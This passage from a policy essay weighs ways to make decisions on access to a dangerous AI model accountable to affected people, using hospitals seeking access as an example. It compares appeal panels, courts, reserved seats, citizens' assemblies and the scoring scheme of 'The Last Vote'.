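The simplest remedy is to publish reasons. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose letting an independent supervisor read the whole record of a decision and letting the public see who made it, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. Officials could withhold details only for a stated reason and period. If the controllers told the hospitals that they feared a leak through one of the network's contractors, the hospitals could replace the contractor and apply again, rather than risk spending months fixing the wrong thing.

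An appeal would add a right to be heard. The World Bank's Inspection Panel is a useful precedent. Grant and Keohane describe it as a check on whether the Bank follows its own policies. People who believe that a Bank project has harmed them can bring a complaint without asking their government. A similar panel for access decisions could hear from a hospital that was refused access, patients, or people who feared that an approval endangered them. The panel would be stronger if it could send a decision back to the controllers and require new reasons by a deadline.

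Courts can impose consequences as well as hear complaints, but only for parties within their jurisdiction, and a treaty body may be immune from national courts. The founders would therefore have to accept a court's jurisdiction in the agreement itself and allow foreigners to sue. Even then, judges are better at deciding whether controllers followed their rules than whether a particular hospital can keep a dangerous model secure.

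Reserved seats would give outsiders a say before a decision takes effect. Suppose a nine-member body reserves two seats for countries outside the founding group, and six members must approve a request. Those two members would need four more votes to approve a request and two more to block it. They could at least see the evidence and object. However, two governments cannot represent all the excluded countries equally well, and Brazil's delegate might have no particular interest in Spanish hospitals.

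Weighting votes by population seems fairer, and some proposals would already distribute part of a project's ownership this way to countries in good standing. Population weights make more sense for general rules, such as how much access poorer countries should receive, than for individual requests, because population is a poor measure of how much a particular decision affects people. Spain has about 0.6 per cent of the world's population and India has roughly thirty times as many people, so India would have roughly thirty times Spain's vote on whether Spanish hospitals could repair their software.

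A citizens' assembly would avoid relying on governments. Its members, chosen by lottery, would hear from experts, discuss the question and make recommendations. A worldwide assembly of 1,000 people would include about six Spaniards, perhaps none of whom had recently been in hospital. The assembly might still be good at deciding which risks are worth taking for medical care, because that is a question of values on which a security agency has no special authority. Its recommendations would have little force unless the controllers had to adopt them or explain publicly why they had not.

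None of these remedies gives affected people a veto. When the hospitals apply for access, a veto would do little for the patients because it could only block access, so they need someone who can overturn a bad refusal.

### The scheme in "The Last Vote"

*The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) goes further by including affected people in a formula for assessing AI systems. It focuses mainly on the harm language models can do to democracy, such as through election propaganda or surveillance. A committee would score each system for seven kinds of harm. Seven groups would influence the assessment: democratic institutions, civil society organisations, regulators, technical experts, affected communities, industry and academic researchers. The committee could demand changes to a system that scored above 0.6 out of 1, and could suspend the use of one that scored above 0.8 pending a full review.

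Each group's weight grows exponentially with the sum of three parts: how well its view fits the model of past incidents, its expertise, and how severely the system affects it. The multiplier for severity ranges from 0.8 to 2.0, and affected communities can receive the maximum. The multiplier for expertise ranges from 0.5 to 1.5.

The weights depend heavily on how each group is scored. Suppose that expertise and impact each run from 0 to 1, and that two groups are equal on the first part. The experts score 1 for expertise and 0 for impact, for a total of 1.5 × 1 = 1.5. The affected community scores 0 for expertise and 1 for impact, for a total of 2.0 × 1 = 2.0. The community's weight is then e^(2.0 − 1.5) ≈ 1.65 times the experts'. If an official scores the impact at 0.5 instead, the community's total falls to 1.0 and its weight to e^(1.0 − 1.5) ≈ 0.61 times the experts'. Whoever assigns the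 scores therefore has more power than any of the groups. Sahoo and Chhawacharia don't explain how these weights enter the final score, whose coefficients come from data on past incidents.

If the groups cannot agree, the decision defaults to the most protective assessment from the communities directly affected. That works when one community faces a danger and nobody else has much at stake. But the rule does not determine whose protection comes first when there are affected people on both sides, as with the hospitals' request. Spanish patients want the hospitals to have the model so that they are safe from attack, and people elsewhere may want access refused for the same reason.

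The scheme also promises "veto rights" in high-risk cases. An affected community can petition for an independent review, the committee must then reconsider, and the developer must show that it has reduced the risk. This is a good form of appeal, but it is not a veto in the usual sense. Sahoo and Chhawacharia have not yet tested the scheme, though they plan to apply it to past failures such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal over political use of Facebook data. They admit that they have no clear method for choosing legitimate community representatives.

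| Remedy | Information | Voice | Veto | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Yes, apart from secrets | No | No | Bad publicity |
| Appeal panel | Yes, for those who complain | Yes | No | It can make controllers decide again |
| Courts | What the judge orders released | Yes, for those allowed to sue | No | Cancelled decisions or damages |
| Reserved seats | Yes, for the seat holders | Yes | Only if the voting rule gives one | Only through their votes |
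| Population-weighted shares | Through governments | Through governments | Only for a large enough bloc | Only through votes |
| Citizens' assembly | Yes, for its members | Yes | Not unless its decisions bind | Publicity if controllers ignore it |
| Sahoo and Chhawacharia's scheme | Published scores | Yes, by weight | No, despite the name | The committee can suspend a system |

An appeal panel that must publish its findings probably offers the patients the most for the least trouble. It doesn't require anyone to define a world electorate or give up a vote, so powerful states have less reason to refuse it.

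### Delay, secrets and unrepresentative governments

Most access decisions don't need a citizens' assembly, which would be too slow to respond to an attack. An assembly could review the general criteria once a year, officials could apply them within days, and decisions could stand while a panel heard appeals. In an emergency, controllers could stop a model and explain afterwards. They should consult widely beforehand mainly on decisions they cannot reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.

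Secrecy is a harder problem, because the hospitals' application might list unrepaired flaws and the reason for a refusal might reveal an intelligence source. A large assembly should see neither. British courts sometimes appoint a security-cleared "special advocate" to challenge secret evidence on behalf of someone who isn't allowed to see it. A panel could appoint one for a hospital that was refused access. Special advocates usually can't discuss the secret evidence with the excluded person, so mistakes that only the hospital could correct may remain. Using an advocate is still better than leaving the evidence unchallenged.

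Wider participation could also strengthen governments that do not represent their people. If a joint body gave seats or population-weighted votes to every state, an authoritarian government might use its seat or votes to obtain a model for surveillance or to deny its opponents access. Sahoo and Chhawacharia say that authoritarian countries should not use their scheme, because officials could use it for surveillance and repression. That may be prudent, but people who already have no say in their own government would also have none in international oversight.

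Advocacy groups could speak for people who did not choose the controllers, but nobody elects these groups either. Grant and Keohane point out that most answer mainly to their donors and members, and that they make mistakes. In 1995 Greenpeace ran a damaging campaign against Shell over the disposal of the Brent Spar, a North Sea oil installation, and later admitted that it had greatly overestimated the oil on board. Advocacy groups should therefore be able to submit evidence and ask for a review, but not to vote on behalf of people who never chose them.

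People and organizations could have the right to complain directly, without going through a government or an advocacy group. A hospital in an authoritarian country could apply to the panel in its own name, and the panel could judge the hospital's security and need without giving the government a vote. The government might still punish the hospital for complaining, or force it to hand over the model once it had access. Providing the model as a service that the developer could switch off would limit the danger of a forced handover, but the panel could do little to prevent punishment.
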